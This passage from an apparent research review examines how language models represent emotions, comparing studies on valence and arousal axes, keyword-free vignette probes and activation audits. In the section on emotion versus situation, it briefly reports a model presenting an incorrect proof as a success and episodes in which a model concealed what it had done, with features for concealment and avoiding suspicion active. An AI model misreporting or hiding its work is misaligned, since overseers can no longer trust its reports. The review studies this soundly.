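At layer 31, the first component accounts for 26.7% of the variation and correlates with valence at 0.72. The second accounts for 13.4% and correlates with arousal at 0.67. With only 45 rated emotions, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from 0.54 to 0.85 for valence and from 0.48 to 0.80 for arousal. Claude's correlations fall inside both intervals, so the lower valence correlation is not evidence of a real difference between the models. Each component is almost uncorrelated with the other rating (−0.13 and −0.02), so the two axes are not just mixtures of valence and arousal.

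Emotions also form similar clusters in the two models. When Hollowell sorted Gemma's vectors into ten clusters, those for joy, anger and fear matched Claude's best. The boundaries between clusters were less reliable, since repeating the procedure from a different random start moved many emotions to another cluster.

Hollowell then repeated the measurements at all 46 layers, numbered 0 to 45. The top row of the table uses averaged token embeddings, before layer 0 has run. "Shared neighbours" counts how many of an emotion's ten nearest emotions are also among its ten nearest at layer 31.

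| Layers | Similarity to layer 31 | Shared neighbours | Valence correlation | Arousal correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings only | 0.882 | – | 0.479 | 0.179 |
| 0–11 | 0.887 | 6.93 | 0.465 | 0.229 |
| 12–21 | 0.898 | 7.09 | 0.476 | 0.245 |
| 22–26 | 0.978 | 8.82 | 0.685 | 0.272 |
| 27–34 | 0.999 | 9.76 | 0.735 | 0.646 |
| 35–40 | 0.998 | 9.55 | 0.735 | 0.729 |
| 41–45 | 0.949 | 8.47 | 0.648 | 0.646 |

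The arrangement of emotions changes little up to layer 21, reorganises between layers 22 and 26, and is then almost constant from layer 27 to layer 34. High values near layer 31 are partly guaranteed in the first two columns, because they use that layer as the standard. But the valence correlation, which doesn't depend on layer 31, rises at the same depth.

The vectors also become readable as words between layers 22 and 23. Hollowell applied a logit lens at every layer and ranked each emotion's own word among the 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The median rank improved from about 23,700 to 5,400. This change may not be specific to emotion, since Hollowell did not check whether other kinds of words become readable at the same depth.

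The similarity falls again in the last layers. The size of the hidden states also drops abruptly between layers 42 and 43, after growing almost steadily. Most emotions keep the same neighbours, so Hollowell attributes the change to the model preparing its output rather than to a new arrangement of emotions.

Arousal is much less regular across layers than valence. Its correlation with the second component changes sign repeatedly in the first 27 layers, so the table omits the sign there. The correlation is −0.28 at layer 10, 0.47 at layer 17 and −0.41 at layer 26, and it stays positive only from layer 27. The second component therefore mostly captures something other than arousal in the earlier layers.

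Arousal still seems to be present in those layers. At layer 26, the second component alone correlates with arousal at 0.41 in absolute value, but the best combination of the second and third reaches 0.71. At layer 31, the values are 0.67 and 0.75. Two components always fit at least as well as one, but the gain at layer 26 is too large to dismiss. Sofroniew and colleagues had also noticed that a mixture of these two components represented arousal, depending on the layer.

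### What the layers add to the words

Hollowell computed the top row of the table by looking up the fixed embedding of every token in the same stories and averaging them in the same way. Much of the arrangement is already present in these averages. "Afraid" and "scared" have a cosine similarity of 0.960, compared with 0.987 at layer 31. The stories do not name the emotion they depict, so stories about similar emotions evidently use similar words.

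The valence correlation is already 0.48 in the embeddings and rises no higher in the first 22 layers, so nearly all of the later gain comes with the reorganisation at layers 22 to 26. But averaging over 1,200 stories obscures much of what context does to individual words. For example, an early layer could change the meaning of "happy" after "not" without changing the average for happiness.

The measure of arousal rises from 0.18 in the embeddings to 0.67 at layer 31, and Hollowell concludes that the network has to build its own representation of arousal. This may be too strong, because the figure of 0.18 shows only that arousal is not the second-largest direction among the averaged embeddings. Arousal could still lie along the third or be spread over several. Layer 26 would also have seemed to contain little information about arousal if only its second component had been examined. Testing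 combinations of the embeddings' components would show how much of this information the words already contain.

### Opposite valence curves in two smaller models

van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, found that the depth at which valence appears differs greatly between models. They studied Gemma-4-E4B, which has 42 layers, and Apertus-8B, which has 32 layers and openly published training data. Both are instruction-tuned. Each model wrote its own set of stories for the 171 emotions, and each then read both sets. The table gives the correlation between the first component and human valence ratings at selected layers.

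| Model and layer | Stories by Apertus | Stories by Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B, layer 1 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Apertus-8B, layer 9 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Apertus-8B, layer 17 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Apertus-8B, layer 20 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Apertus-8B, layer 23 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Apertus-8B, layer 31 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, layer 4 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, layer 13 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, layer 16 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
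| Gemma-4-E4B, layer 17 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, layer 30 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, layer 40 | 0.01 | 0.18 |

In Apertus-8B, valence is almost absent from the first component until after the middle of the network, then rises within a few layers. In Gemma-4-E4B, it is strongest between layers 13 and 16, then drops sharply at layer 17 and stays low. Reading only the layer two-thirds of the way through, as the Claude study did, would therefore show a clear valence axis in Apertus-8B and almost none in Gemma-4-E4B.

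There are only nine stories for each emotion, compared with 1,200 in the larger studies. Nine stories can't cover all 100 topics, so differences in topic may not cancel out. But the sudden changes are unlikely to be noise, because they occur at nearly the same layers with both sets of stories.

### How the arrangement can stay stable while the axis moves

van der Ben and colleagues also compared the layers using centred kernel alignment (CKA). Like representational similarity analysis, this method compares the relations among the emotions and ignores any rotation of the whole space. A score of 1 means the same arrangement. In Apertus-8B, the late rise in valence comes with a real reorganisation, and CKA between layers falls as low as 0.33. In Gemma-4-E4B, no two layers score below 0.73, and nothing dramatic happens at layer 17, where the valence correlation collapses.

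These results are compatible because the first principal component is simply the direction along which the emotions vary most, and a small change can decide which direction that is. Suppose a layer represents only four emotions, with valence as the first number and arousal as the second:

- Joy: (1.1, 1.0)
- Contentment: (1.1, −1.0)
- Rage: (−1.1, 1.0)
- Gloom: (−1.1, −1.0)

The emotions vary slightly more in valence, so the first component is valence. Suppose the next layer shrinks the valence values to 1.0 and −1.0 and stretches the arousal values to 1.1 and −1.1. The four emotions still form almost the same rectangle, and CKA between the two layers is 0.98. But the first component is now arousal, and its correlation with valence has fallen from 1 to 0.

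In Gemma-4-E4B, an unknown property may similarly have overtaken valence at layer 17. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude from the stable arrangement that the valence information is preserved. This is plausible, but with a CKA of 0.73 some of it could have been lost, and they did not check by training a classifier to predict valence from the later layers.

The low values in the first half of Apertus-8B probably have a similar explanation. With Gemma's stories, the correlation falls from 0.37 at layer 1 to 0.09 at layer 2, then stays within 0.002 of that value up to layer 10. The arrangement of the emotions is also practically identical across these layers. Layer 2 seems to add one very large component to the residual stream, which outweighs valence and remains in later layers. This component may be unrelated to emotion. It could, for example, reflect differences in story length, since the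 researchers appear to have averaged over all the tokens of a story, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues started at the 50th.

The direction of the valence axis can also change from layer to layer. Van der Ben and colleagues compared valence directions at different layers of Apertus-8B, using the model's own stories, and found no pair with an absolute cosine similarity above 0.49. If a layer rotates all the emotion vectors together, the distances among them stay the same, but a valence direction or emotion vector computed at an earlier layer no longer points in the right direction.

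### The dispute over arousal

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, found no single component for arousal. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models, using Reddit comments instead of stories. The comments came from GoEmotions, which has 27 emotion labels. For each emotion, they took the average hidden state at the last token and subtracted the average for neutral comments. They also asked each model to rate the valence and arousal of the 27 emotion words.

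In Llama, the first component correlated with rated valence at up to 0.89, but no component correlated with arousal at more than 0.54. Sun and colleagues then used ridge regression, which predicts the ratings from a weighted combination of components and penalizes large weights. This raised the correlation for arousal to 0.87 in Llama and about 0.8 in the Qwen models. Human ratings gave results similar to or better than those from the models' own ratings.

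A combination fitted to only 27 emotions can match them well without capturing arousal in general. Sun and colleagues tested their axes on 44,728 English words with human ratings. The valence axis correlated with the ratings at up to 0.71, but the arousal axis reached only 0.23. They argue that a single word gives too little context to judge arousal. That may be right, but the test still only weakly supports the fitted arousal axis.

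Hollowell investigated why the second component captured arousal in Gemma 2 27B but not in these models. When the components were recomputed on random subsets of 27 emotions, arousal moved off the second component in about two out of three subsets, and the median correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.43. Other possible explanations had smaller effects. The correlation fell only to 0.62 when neutral directions were not removed, and to 0.64 with the word ratings that Sun and colleagues had used. With a fitted combination of components, Hollowell obtained a correlation of 0.89 for arousal, close to the 0.87 that Sun and colleagues had obtained.

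The size of the list matters because the second and third components in Gemma explain similar shares of the variation, 13.4% and 11.6%. Leaving out a few emotions can change their order or mix them, as in the example of the rectangle. Valence is less likely to be affected at this layer because the first component is twice as large as the second. Hollowell's test shows that a short list is enough to produce the negative result, but the list may not have been the only cause, since Sun and colleagues also used a different kind of text and read a different token.

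Even with all 171 emotions, van der Ben and colleagues found that the clarity of the arousal axis depended on which model had written the stories. The correlation between the second component and arousal never exceeded 0.21 in either model with stories by Apertus, but it reached 0.45 in Apertus-8B and 0.43 in Gemma-4-E4B with stories by Gemma. Since Apertus-8B gave a clearer result on Gemma's stories than on its own, the difference is not simply due to models doing better on text they wrote themselves. The researchers suggest that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and in bodily signs of arousal, but they did not check this.

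Claude's stories gave 0.67 in Hollowell's study, possibly because Claude conveys arousal better than either smaller model. But Hollowell also used over 130 times as many stories per emotion and had a different model read them. To isolate the author's effect, a study would need one model to read equally large sets of stories by different authors.

Images show the same contrast between valence and arousal. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026) computed vectors for Ekman's six emotions in three models that process both text and images. The vectors came from seven sources, including stories by three language models, photographs of faces and artificial scenes. Across sources, the first component matched human valence fairly consistently, but the match between the second component and arousal varied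 much more. That match was weak for some text sources and some image sources, so the medium alone cannot explain the variation.

The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether arousal is the second-largest direction, which depends on the list of emotions, the texts and the layer. Sun and colleagues recovered arousal well by combining several components, and so did Hollowell. The evidence for a single large direction is much stronger for valence, although in Gemma-4-E4B that direction is not the largest at every depth.

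### Flat or curved, few dimensions or many

An emotion vector is a straight line through the hidden-state space, so it would describe emotions poorly if they lay along a strongly curved surface. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, tested this mainly on Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. They asked the models to classify GoEmotions comments, kept the hidden states for comments that the model classified correctly, and trained a classifier for each pair of emotions. They then placed two emotions further apart on a map the more accurately the classifier distinguished them.

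The maps resemble a V, with neutral at the point and strongly positive and strongly negative emotions at the ends of the two arms. Human ratings often show the same pattern, where intense emotions of either kind tend to have high arousal. After rotating and scaling the maps to fit human ratings as closely as possible, Choi and Weber found that they matched better than chance in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32, including all of its last 14.

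They then compared a map that uses straight-line distances with one that measures distances along the data, from neighbour to neighbour. The second method preserved neighbourhoods clearly better only when the map had a single dimension, and the two were nearly equal with more dimensions. Flattening a V onto a line puts its two arms on top of each other, while measuring along the arms unrolls it. Choi and Weber describe the space as almost Euclidean, so straight emotion vectors are a reasonable approximation. Hollowell found only a faint V in Gemma 2 27B, where the correlation between the strength of an emotion's valence and its position on the arousal component was 0.24.

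Sun and colleagues instead describe the arrangement as a circle, like Russell's. To measure how closely the emotions fit a ring, they divided the average distance from the fitted centre by the standard deviation of those distances. The result was 4.08 for Llama, 3.13 for Qwen3-8B and 2.76 for Qwen3-14B. A perfect ring would give an infinite value, but points spread evenly over a disc would still give about 2.8. The evidence for a ring is therefore fairly good in Llama and weak in the larger Qwen model.

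Researchers also disagree about how many dimensions the arrangement has. *Emotions Where Art Thou* describes a low-dimensional emotional space and uses up to 50 dimensions for it. Choi and Weber found the variation spread over about 17 dimensions in Gemma-2-9B, close to the maximum of 19 for the 20 emotions they compared. Their number is high partly because their classifiers separated almost every pair of emotions with high accuracy, which made all the distances similar. Twenty points at equal distances from one another always need 19 dimensions. A few directions can still matter more than the rest, even if they don't account for all the differences between emotions.

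### Similarity across languages and models

The eight data sets in *Emotions Where Art Thou* cover English, Spanish, German, Hindi, Italian and French, and range from tweets to eighteenth- and nineteenth-century plays. Depending on the model, the emotion directions from these data sets had an average cosine similarity of 0.83 to 0.94 with those from the rewritten sentences. The similarity was about as high in the other languages as in English. The order of emotions along the first three components was also stable across layers. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the average rank correlation between layers was 0.87 for the first component, 0.83 for the second and 0.80 for the third.

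The finer structure carried over less well. Classifiers working in the shared space identified the emotion of human-written texts with only 39–47% accuracy, though this was above chance. In the instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2, about half of the layers strongly distorted the distances among emotional texts. The study describes its second component as dominance, the feeling of being in control, and reports something like arousal only in the fourth. These interpretations are based on the order of a few emotions and were not compared with human ratings. The study's short list of emotions may also have affected the order of the components, as a short list did in Hollowell's test.

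Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, compared six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. Jeong gave each version the same short passages about 21 emotional states, including neutral, and calculated the similarity of every pair of emotions from the last token's hidden state. The calculation used the layer where the emotions were furthest apart, which was between 25% and 58% of the way through the model. Between the instruction-tuned versions of five of the models, the rank correlation of these similarities ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, with a mean of 0.83, and was highest for two generations of Llama.

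The exception was Gemma-3 1B. Its instruction-tuned version correlated with those five at only 0.53–0.63, and its base version at about 0.2 with every other model, including its own tuned version. Cosine comparisons were unreliable in the base version because the hidden states of even unrelated neutral sentences pointed in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.997. The model was also numerically unstable in its later layers. Jeong therefore doesn't interpret the low correlations as a different understanding of emotion.

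The agreement among the other five models could come partly from the passages. If the texts about fear and anxiety share many words, any model that registers those words will place the two emotions close together. Jeong did not measure how much of the agreement is already present in the token embeddings. In Hollowell's study, the arrangement in the embeddings already had a similarity of 0.88 to the arrangement at layer 31. Jeong also chose the best layer separately for each model, so the result doesn't show that the models arrange emotions alike at the same depth.

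In a direct comparison, Xing and colleagues found that the choice of stimuli affected the arrangement of emotions more than the choice of model. The median correlation between arrangements was 0.95 when different models processed the same source of stimuli and 0.66 when one model processed different sources. However, six emotions give only 15 pairs to compare, and much of the largest change came from one collection of face photographs in which disgust lay unusually close to happiness.

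Models can also arrange emotions similarly while using different directions to represent them. In two of the models, Ministral-3 and Qwen3-VL, the vectors for the same emotion had a cosine similarity near zero. Xing and colleagues found the rotation that best matched five of the emotions between the models and applied it to the sixth. The similarity for that emotion rose to between 0.13 and 0.45, depending on the source, while random vectors stayed near zero. The two models therefore share part of the arrangement, but five emotions are not enough to predict accurately where the sixth will lie.

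## Whether the signal is emotional meaning or emotion words

When a probe labels the sentence "I was devastated by the loss" as sadness, it may be using information in the hidden state about what happened to the speaker, or it may have learned only to associate the word "devastated" with sadness. Testing the probe on new texts doesn't distinguish between these explanations if those texts also contain emotion words. The same problem applies to emotion vectors, since those for fear and anxiety could be similar only because stories about the two emotions share a vocabulary.

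Keeman argues that this problem affects every earlier study, because the texts contain emotion words. *AIPsy-Affect*, a follow-up by Keeman (2026), extends the criticism to the stories in the Claude study, but this goes too far because the prompt for those stories banned such words. Tak and colleagues quote two examples from crowd-enVENT, "I baked a delicious strawberry cobbler" for pride and "A housemate came at me with a knife" for fear, and neither names an emotion. But these collections have no neutral texts that match the emotional ones in everything else, so vocabulary could still explain a good deal of the signal.

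### Vignettes without emotion words

Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 vignettes that convey an emotion only through events and behaviour. There are twelve for each of Plutchik's eight emotions, four on each of three topics. The topics for grief, for example, are a death, the end of a career and the end of a relationship. In one vignette, a woman has laid the kitchen table for two as usual, but a photo and a small urn stand at the second place.

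Keeman also wrote 96 neutral scenes on the same topics. In one closely matched pair from *AIPsy-Affect*, a man learns from bank papers that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund in six withdrawals. In the neutral version, the papers show six automatic deposits and a growing balance.

Keeman ran the texts through Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. Keeman trained one kind of probe to separate emotional from neutral scenes and another to tell the eight emotions apart. For comparison, Keeman also trained the second kind on the 80 crowd-enVENT texts with emotion words.

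The scores are AUROCs, where chance is 0.5 and 1.000 means the probe ranks every pair of texts correctly. For the eight emotions, Keeman reports a single combined score and compares it with 12.5%, which is the chance level for accuracy rather than AUROC.

| Model | Emotional or neutral: layer where score reaches ceiling | Eight emotions, texts with keywords | Eight emotions, vignettes | Trained on keywords, tested on vignettes | Trained on vignettes, tested on keywords |
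|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, tuned | 4 of 16 | 0.999 | 0.933 | 0.809 | 0.924 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base | 6 of 16 | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.852 | 0.961 |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned | 3 of 32 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.925 | 0.950 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 4 of 32 | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.927 | 0.947 |
| Gemma 2 9B, tuned | 4 of 42 | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.921 | 0.956 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 5 of 42 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.943 | 0.958 |

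The probe that separates emotional from neutral text reaches an AUROC of 1.000 in every model, at 9–38% of depth. (Keeman reports both 1.000 and 0.999 for the tuned Gemma.) The eight-way scores range from 0.933 to 0.989. At 0.933, a typical grief vignette would score higher for grief than about 78 of the 84 vignettes about other emotions. A probe that needed words such as "devastated" could not do this well, so the simplest version of the objection fails.

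Every prompt also contained two worked examples with emotion words, which might have raised the scores. When Keeman removed the examples for the tuned 1B model, the scores hardly changed, at 1.000 for detection and 0.938 for the eight emotions.

Keeman also concludes that the models have two separate mechanisms, one that detects emotion without keywords and another that identifies the emotion partly from keywords. The scores don't establish this. Separating emotional from neutral scenes is easier than identifying the emotion, and a score at the ceiling can stay there even if the hidden states lose some information. The drop of 0.011 to 0.066 in the eight-way score may also have causes other than the missing keywords, because the crowd-enVENT texts are people's accounts of their own lives, while the vignettes are third-person scenes by a single writer. Comparing the same vignettes with and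 without an emotion word would isolate the word's effect.

### Transfer between the two kinds of text

Keeman also trained probes on one set of texts and tested them on the other. In all six models, probes trained on the vignettes did better on the keyword texts than probes trained on the keyword texts did on the vignettes. Keeman takes this to mean that the vignettes produce a purer emotional signal, whereas a probe trained on keyword texts learns to depend partly on the keywords.

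But the keyword texts are easier for any probe, so some asymmetry would appear even if both probes had learned equally general features. A fairer test compares each probe with one trained on the same kind of text as the test set. In the tuned 1B model, the keyword-trained probe scores 0.124 lower than that baseline and the vignette-trained probe 0.075 lower. In the base 1B model, the gaps are 0.102 and 0.039. In each of the four larger models, the two gaps differ by only 0.004 to 0.022. Keeman's explanation therefore has good support in the 1B models and little in the larger ones.

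The transfer scores matter more than the asymmetry. In the larger models, a probe trained only on texts with emotion words still reaches 0.92–0.94 on the vignettes. Much of what it learns must therefore apply to texts without those words.

### Cues that remain in the vignettes

A text without emotion words can still contain words that suggest an emotion, such as "urn". In *AIPsy-Affect*, Keeman enlarged the collection to 192 vignettes and 192 matched neutral scenes, then scored them with VADER, a tool that rates sentiment mainly from a list of positive and negative words. The emotional scenes scored as more negative, with a test statistic that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.69. The strongly rated words included "death" and "died", but none named an emotion.

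A fixed list of such words cannot by itself explain a score of 1.000. Keeman does not report results for a classifier trained on the vignettes' own word counts. That would be a harder test, since a similar classifier came within nine points of the best probe in *From Encoding to Generation*.

Keeman also tested an off-the-shelf classifier, a small language model trained to recognise emotions. It picked the intended emotion for 82.5% of a set of keyword texts but only 5.2% of the vignettes, below the 14.3% expected from guessing among its seven categories. It scored below chance because it tended to choose "disgust" for most of the emotions. The classifier did somewhat better at separating emotional from neutral scenes, with an AUROC of about 0.73.

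Keeman sees the same pattern here as in the large models, where detecting emotion is easier than identifying it. But the classifier may depend on emotion words, or some vignettes may not clearly convey the intended emotion. Keeman wrote all the vignettes and had no panel of readers check them.

The probes' eight-way scores show that vignettes with the same label share something, but this could include Keeman's habits in writing about each emotion. Topic could also contribute to the scores. There are four vignettes for each combination of emotion and topic, so when cross-validation tests one, some of the other three are usually in the training set. A probe could then learn to recognise 24 kinds of scene and the label that goes with each. Training on two topics and testing on the third would rule this out.

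Keeman comes closest to such a test by comparing hidden states directly, to see whether vignettes about the same emotion on different topics produce more similar states than vignettes about different emotions. None of the 48 tests, one for each emotion in each model, remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Keeman estimates that the tests had only a 20–40% chance of detecting differences of the size observed, so the result is inconclusive.

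The small number of texts also makes the scores imprecise. With 96 vignettes and five-fold cross-validation, each test fold has two or three vignettes per emotion. The 95% confidence interval for the tuned 1B model's score of 0.933 is 0.904 to 0.963. The interval for the base 8B model extends to 1.003, although an AUROC cannot exceed 1. Ordinary confidence intervals describe scores this close to the maximum poorly.

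### Emotion or a vivid story

The emotional vignettes are also more vivid than their neutral counterparts, so the detection probe might be responding to rich description. To check, Keeman wrote 24 neutral narratives on subjects such as watchmaking, tidal flats and morning markets. They have about as much sensory detail as the emotional vignettes and average 105 words, compared with 116. The probe for the tuned 1B model, the only one Keeman tested this way, gave them an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional. None exceeded 0.5, and the highest probability was 0.34, for a narrative about a salt flat.

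This makes vividness an unlikely explanation in that model. But Keeman deliberately kept human stakes, relationships, danger and moral conflict out of the 24 narratives. The ordinary neutral scenes include people but have little at stake, so a probe that detected only whether something important was happening to someone would pass both tests.

Keeman also reports the probe's scores on these narratives at layer 0, which average 0.32, and attributes them to the vocabulary. This can't be right if the probe reads the colon after "Answer", as in the rest of the study, because the colon's embedding is the same in every prompt. The scores must come from a later state or a different token, and they are weak evidence of what the words alone contribute.

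### Changing a single number or word

Sofroniew and colleagues controlled for vocabulary more tightly by changing as little as possible in a prompt. In the Tylenol example from the comparison of layers, the doses of 1,000 and 8,000 mg differ by one digit, yet the "terrified" vector was stronger for the larger dose in the late layers. In a similar template, where a user takes Tylenol for back pain, the emotion vectors also activated differently depending on the dose, measured just before the reply. Emotion words can't explain these differences. To respond to the dose, the model has to combine the number with the drug's name and information about safe doses.

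Negation tests the reverse case, in which the emotion word stays and the meaning changes. The layer at which negation has an effect depends on the token. At the emotion word itself, the vector for the negated emotion fades only in the late layers. At "now", the word that ends the user's statement, the negated and non-negated versions already differ in the early layers. At the colon before the reply, they differ only in later layers.

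These demonstrations use a few hand-written prompts, and Sofroniew and colleagues don't give error rates for them. They also tested twelve user messages that each suggest an emotion without naming it, such as one about a dog that died that morning. The vector for the suggested emotion generally matched each message best. Some messages still use strongly emotional language, including "I feel terrible" for guilt and "I want to scream" for anger.

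Hollowell tried a version of this test on the base model Gemma 2 27B, and the intended emotion did not have the highest projection in any of the twelve scenarios. Some vectors gave high readings whatever the text, which hid the differences between scenarios. After Hollowell subtracted each vector's average reading, the intended emotion was among the top 15 for all twelve. Hollowell chose this correction after the stricter test had failed and therefore treats the improvement as a clue for later work. Hollowell also took the readings at the end of the user's message, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues took theirs at the colon before the reply.

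### Where emotion vectors peak in natural text

One way to learn what a vector responds to is to run a large body of text through the model and look at the tokens with the highest projections onto that vector. Hollowell did this for all 171 vectors at layer 31 of Gemma 2 27B, using 47,274 documents with 25.1 million tokens. Hollowell counted a peak as structural if it fell on a numeral, a punctuation mark or other symbol, a space, or a function word such as "the".

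For 90 of the 171 vectors (52.6%), the highest peak fell on a structural token. In 36 of those cases, the token was a numeral. Many of these numerals were digits in placeholders such as "NAME_1", which one collection uses to hide people's names. In these cases, the vector responds to an emotional passage about someone, and its highest value falls on the digit in that person's placeholder.

Over the 20 highest windows for each vector, Hollowell reports a structural share of 48.4%. In a comparison with 200 random directions, the share was 51.5% for the emotion vectors and 66.0% for the random directions. The problem is therefore partly general, probably because some tokens have unusually large hidden states, which give high projections in many directions. The emotion vectors peak on meaningful words more often than random directions do, but only about half the time.

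The true share of irrelevant peaks is higher, because Hollowell did not judge whether the remaining words fit the emotion. Most of the highest-scoring passages for "desperate" and "surprised" had no relevant emotional content. Their peaks fell on words such as "don't" and "couldn't" or on citations, and a patent for a combustion engine ranked highly for both. The peaks also don't separate similar emotions. Eight of the ten vectors in the joy family had their highest peak on the same token, and "frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their top 20 windows.

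Hollowell then looked for each emotion's own word in its 20 highest-scoring documents. Only 148 of these 3,420 documents contained the word, and it was the highest-scoring token in 9 of the 148, or 6.1%. Hollowell concludes that the highest-scoring token is a poor guide to where the emotion is. The result also counts against the idea that the vectors detect emotion words, since more than 95% of the top documents do not contain the emotion's word, although they may contain synonyms.

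The audit undermines any interpretation that depends on one highly activated token, but it weakens readings averaged over a passage less. Hollowell found that whole emotional passages tended to score highly even when their highest-scoring token was irrelevant. Every vector also gave higher readings on its own stories than on natural text, by a median of 2.08 standard deviations of the natural-text readings. This is weaker evidence because Hollowell derived the vectors from those stories.

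Sofroniew and colleagues rejected one of their own classifiers after a similar check. It had identified emotions in held-out dialogues far better than chance, but the passages it scored highest in natural documents had little discernible emotional content. They suspect it had learned peculiarities of the artificial dialogues. Good results on held-out data, the usual test, therefore do not guarantee that a probe will recognise emotion in other kinds of text.

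### Emotion or situation

Even a vector that responds to meaning may respond to something other than emotion, such as the danger of an overdose or the betrayal in a brother's theft. These are present whether or not anyone is terrified or angry. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) argues that models may represent features of a situation, such as how many options remain or whether anyone is watching. Emotion vectors would then pick up only the part of this information that correlates with human emotion words.

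Peiris starts from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, which applies emotion vectors to several episodes. In one, the model has to prove something that cannot be proved. The "desperate" vector rises during the failed attempts and falls when the model settles on a trivial solution. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors then rise as it presents a proof that is wrong. Peiris considers this strange for an emotional state, since the model has achieved nothing, but natural if the vectors track the move from having no way forward to having one.

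The example doesn't separate the two accounts very well, because people are also pleased with wrong proofs as long as they believe them. Many psychologists hold that emotions arise from how a person evaluates a situation, for example whether it is pleasant and who caused it, and Tak and colleagues build on this idea. On this view, a representation of emotion should include information about situations.

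Peiris's more testable point is that a list of emotions can only reveal directions related to those emotions. Anthropic used a different tool, a sparse autoencoder, to study episodes in which the model concealed what it had done. This tool finds recurring directions in the hidden states without a list of emotions. The directions that became active in these episodes concerned things like concealment and avoiding suspicion. The report gives no emotion readings for the episodes, and Peiris proposes taking them. If the emotion vectors changed along with the other directions, that would support the emotional account, whereas if they stayed flat, it would mean that they miss something important.

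The proposal includes no new experiment, and flat readings would show only that the emotion vectors miss some important information, not that they represent situations instead of emotions. To show that, researchers would need texts in which two people react differently to the same event and no emotion word reveals how. The stories in the Claude study partly meet this need because they cover the same 100 topics for every emotion. For example, an eviction notice appears in stories about calm as well as panic. But the writer could vary the details of each story to suit the emotion, so the situations are only broadly the same.

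### Wrong and circular labels

All these tests depend on each text being labelled correctly. In Zhang and Zhong's dataset, Qwen3-32B supplied every label and much of the text, and it also judged the replies in their later experiments.

Zhang and Zhong's paper includes a conspicuously mislabeled message from their dataset. The message, which they use to show how system prompts change a reply, reads "they're all so beautiful!!!! you're amazing!!" and is labeled sadness. One example can't show how common such errors are, and nobody has measured the rate.

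Label errors can raise or lower a probe's measured accuracy. If 10% of the labels were wrong at random, even a probe that recognised every emotion correctly would score about 90%. But if Qwen3-32B makes the same mistake whenever a text has a certain feature, a probe can learn to repeat the mistake, and its wrong answers will be counted as correct. The accuracy of roughly 80% in the best Qwen models therefore measures agreement with Qwen3-32B, which may differ from agreement with people.

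Zhang and Zhong acknowledge this risk of circularity, since Qwen models produced the labels and were also among the models tested. LLaMA models reach similar accuracy, which reduces the concern, but they are still scored against Qwen's labels. When the same judge also labels the replies, an error in a message's label also distorts the comparison between message and reply. For example, a cheerful reply to the compliment above would count as failing to match the user's supposed sadness.

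Each story in the Claude study is labelled with the emotion the model was told to write about, so no model has to infer the label afterwards. But the same model writes and reads the stories. Hollowell avoided this overlap by having Gemma read stories written by Claude, and found a similar arrangement of emotions.

The writers' own labels in crowd-enVENT are a useful check on the layer results, and accuracy on them also rises early and levels off by the middle of the model. But these labels don't give a single correct answer either. Tak and colleagues report that other people who read the descriptions identify the writer's emotion only about half the time, compared with about 7% by chance. The cobbler example, for instance, could easily be read as joy.

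*Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (2026) compares the emotion labels people gave their own social media posts with the judgements of readers and models. A majority vote among readers was hardly better than individual readers at recovering the author's emotion. Models were better than readers at recognising surprise but worse at recognising sadness.

Tak and colleagues kept only the texts where the model and the writer agreed on the emotion, which left about 40% of the collection for some models. This filter removes many doubtful labels, but it also removes the texts whose emotion is hardest to infer. Those texts are the most likely to reveal a difference between recognising emotion words and understanding the situation.

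## How the choice of measurement changes the result

Researchers studying emotion in the same model can get different results only because they use different methods. The list of emotions and who wrote the stories can change the arousal axis, and emotion words in the text can raise a probe's accuracy. Less obvious choices also matter, such as which token to read, what to subtract from the averages and how precisely to store the numbers.

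### Given passages or the model's own stories

Researchers can extract emotion vectors from a model's hidden states while it reads passages written by someone else or while it writes about an emotion itself. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, called these methods comprehension and generation and compared them for 20 emotions. For comprehension, each model read three passages per emotion, and Jeong took the hidden state at the last token. For generation, each model wrote ten stories per emotion, and Jeong took the hidden state halfway through each story.

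Jeong then averaged the cosine similarities between all pairs of emotion vectors and counted a low average as good separation. Generation gave a lower average in all seven cases where both methods were possible. The gap was largest in SmolLM2 1.7B (0.357 for generation against 0.665) and smallest in the base version of Llama 3.2 3B (0.633 against 0.668). Jeong concluded that generation is statistically superior.

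The statistics overstate the certainty of this difference. Jeong tested it only in SmolLM2, by leaving out one text at a time and recalculating the average. This gave ten values for generation, around 0.337, and three for comprehension, around 0.653. All ten were lower than all three, which gives p = 0.007, the smallest value possible with these numbers of texts. The effect size, a Cohen's d of −107.5, is so large because it is the difference divided by the spread of the values. That spread is bound to be tiny, since any two of the ten generation values share eight of their nine stories.

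Low cosine similarity between emotion vectors is also an unreliable sign of their quality. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have cosine similarities close to 0, so by this measure they would be better separated than any of these emotion vectors.

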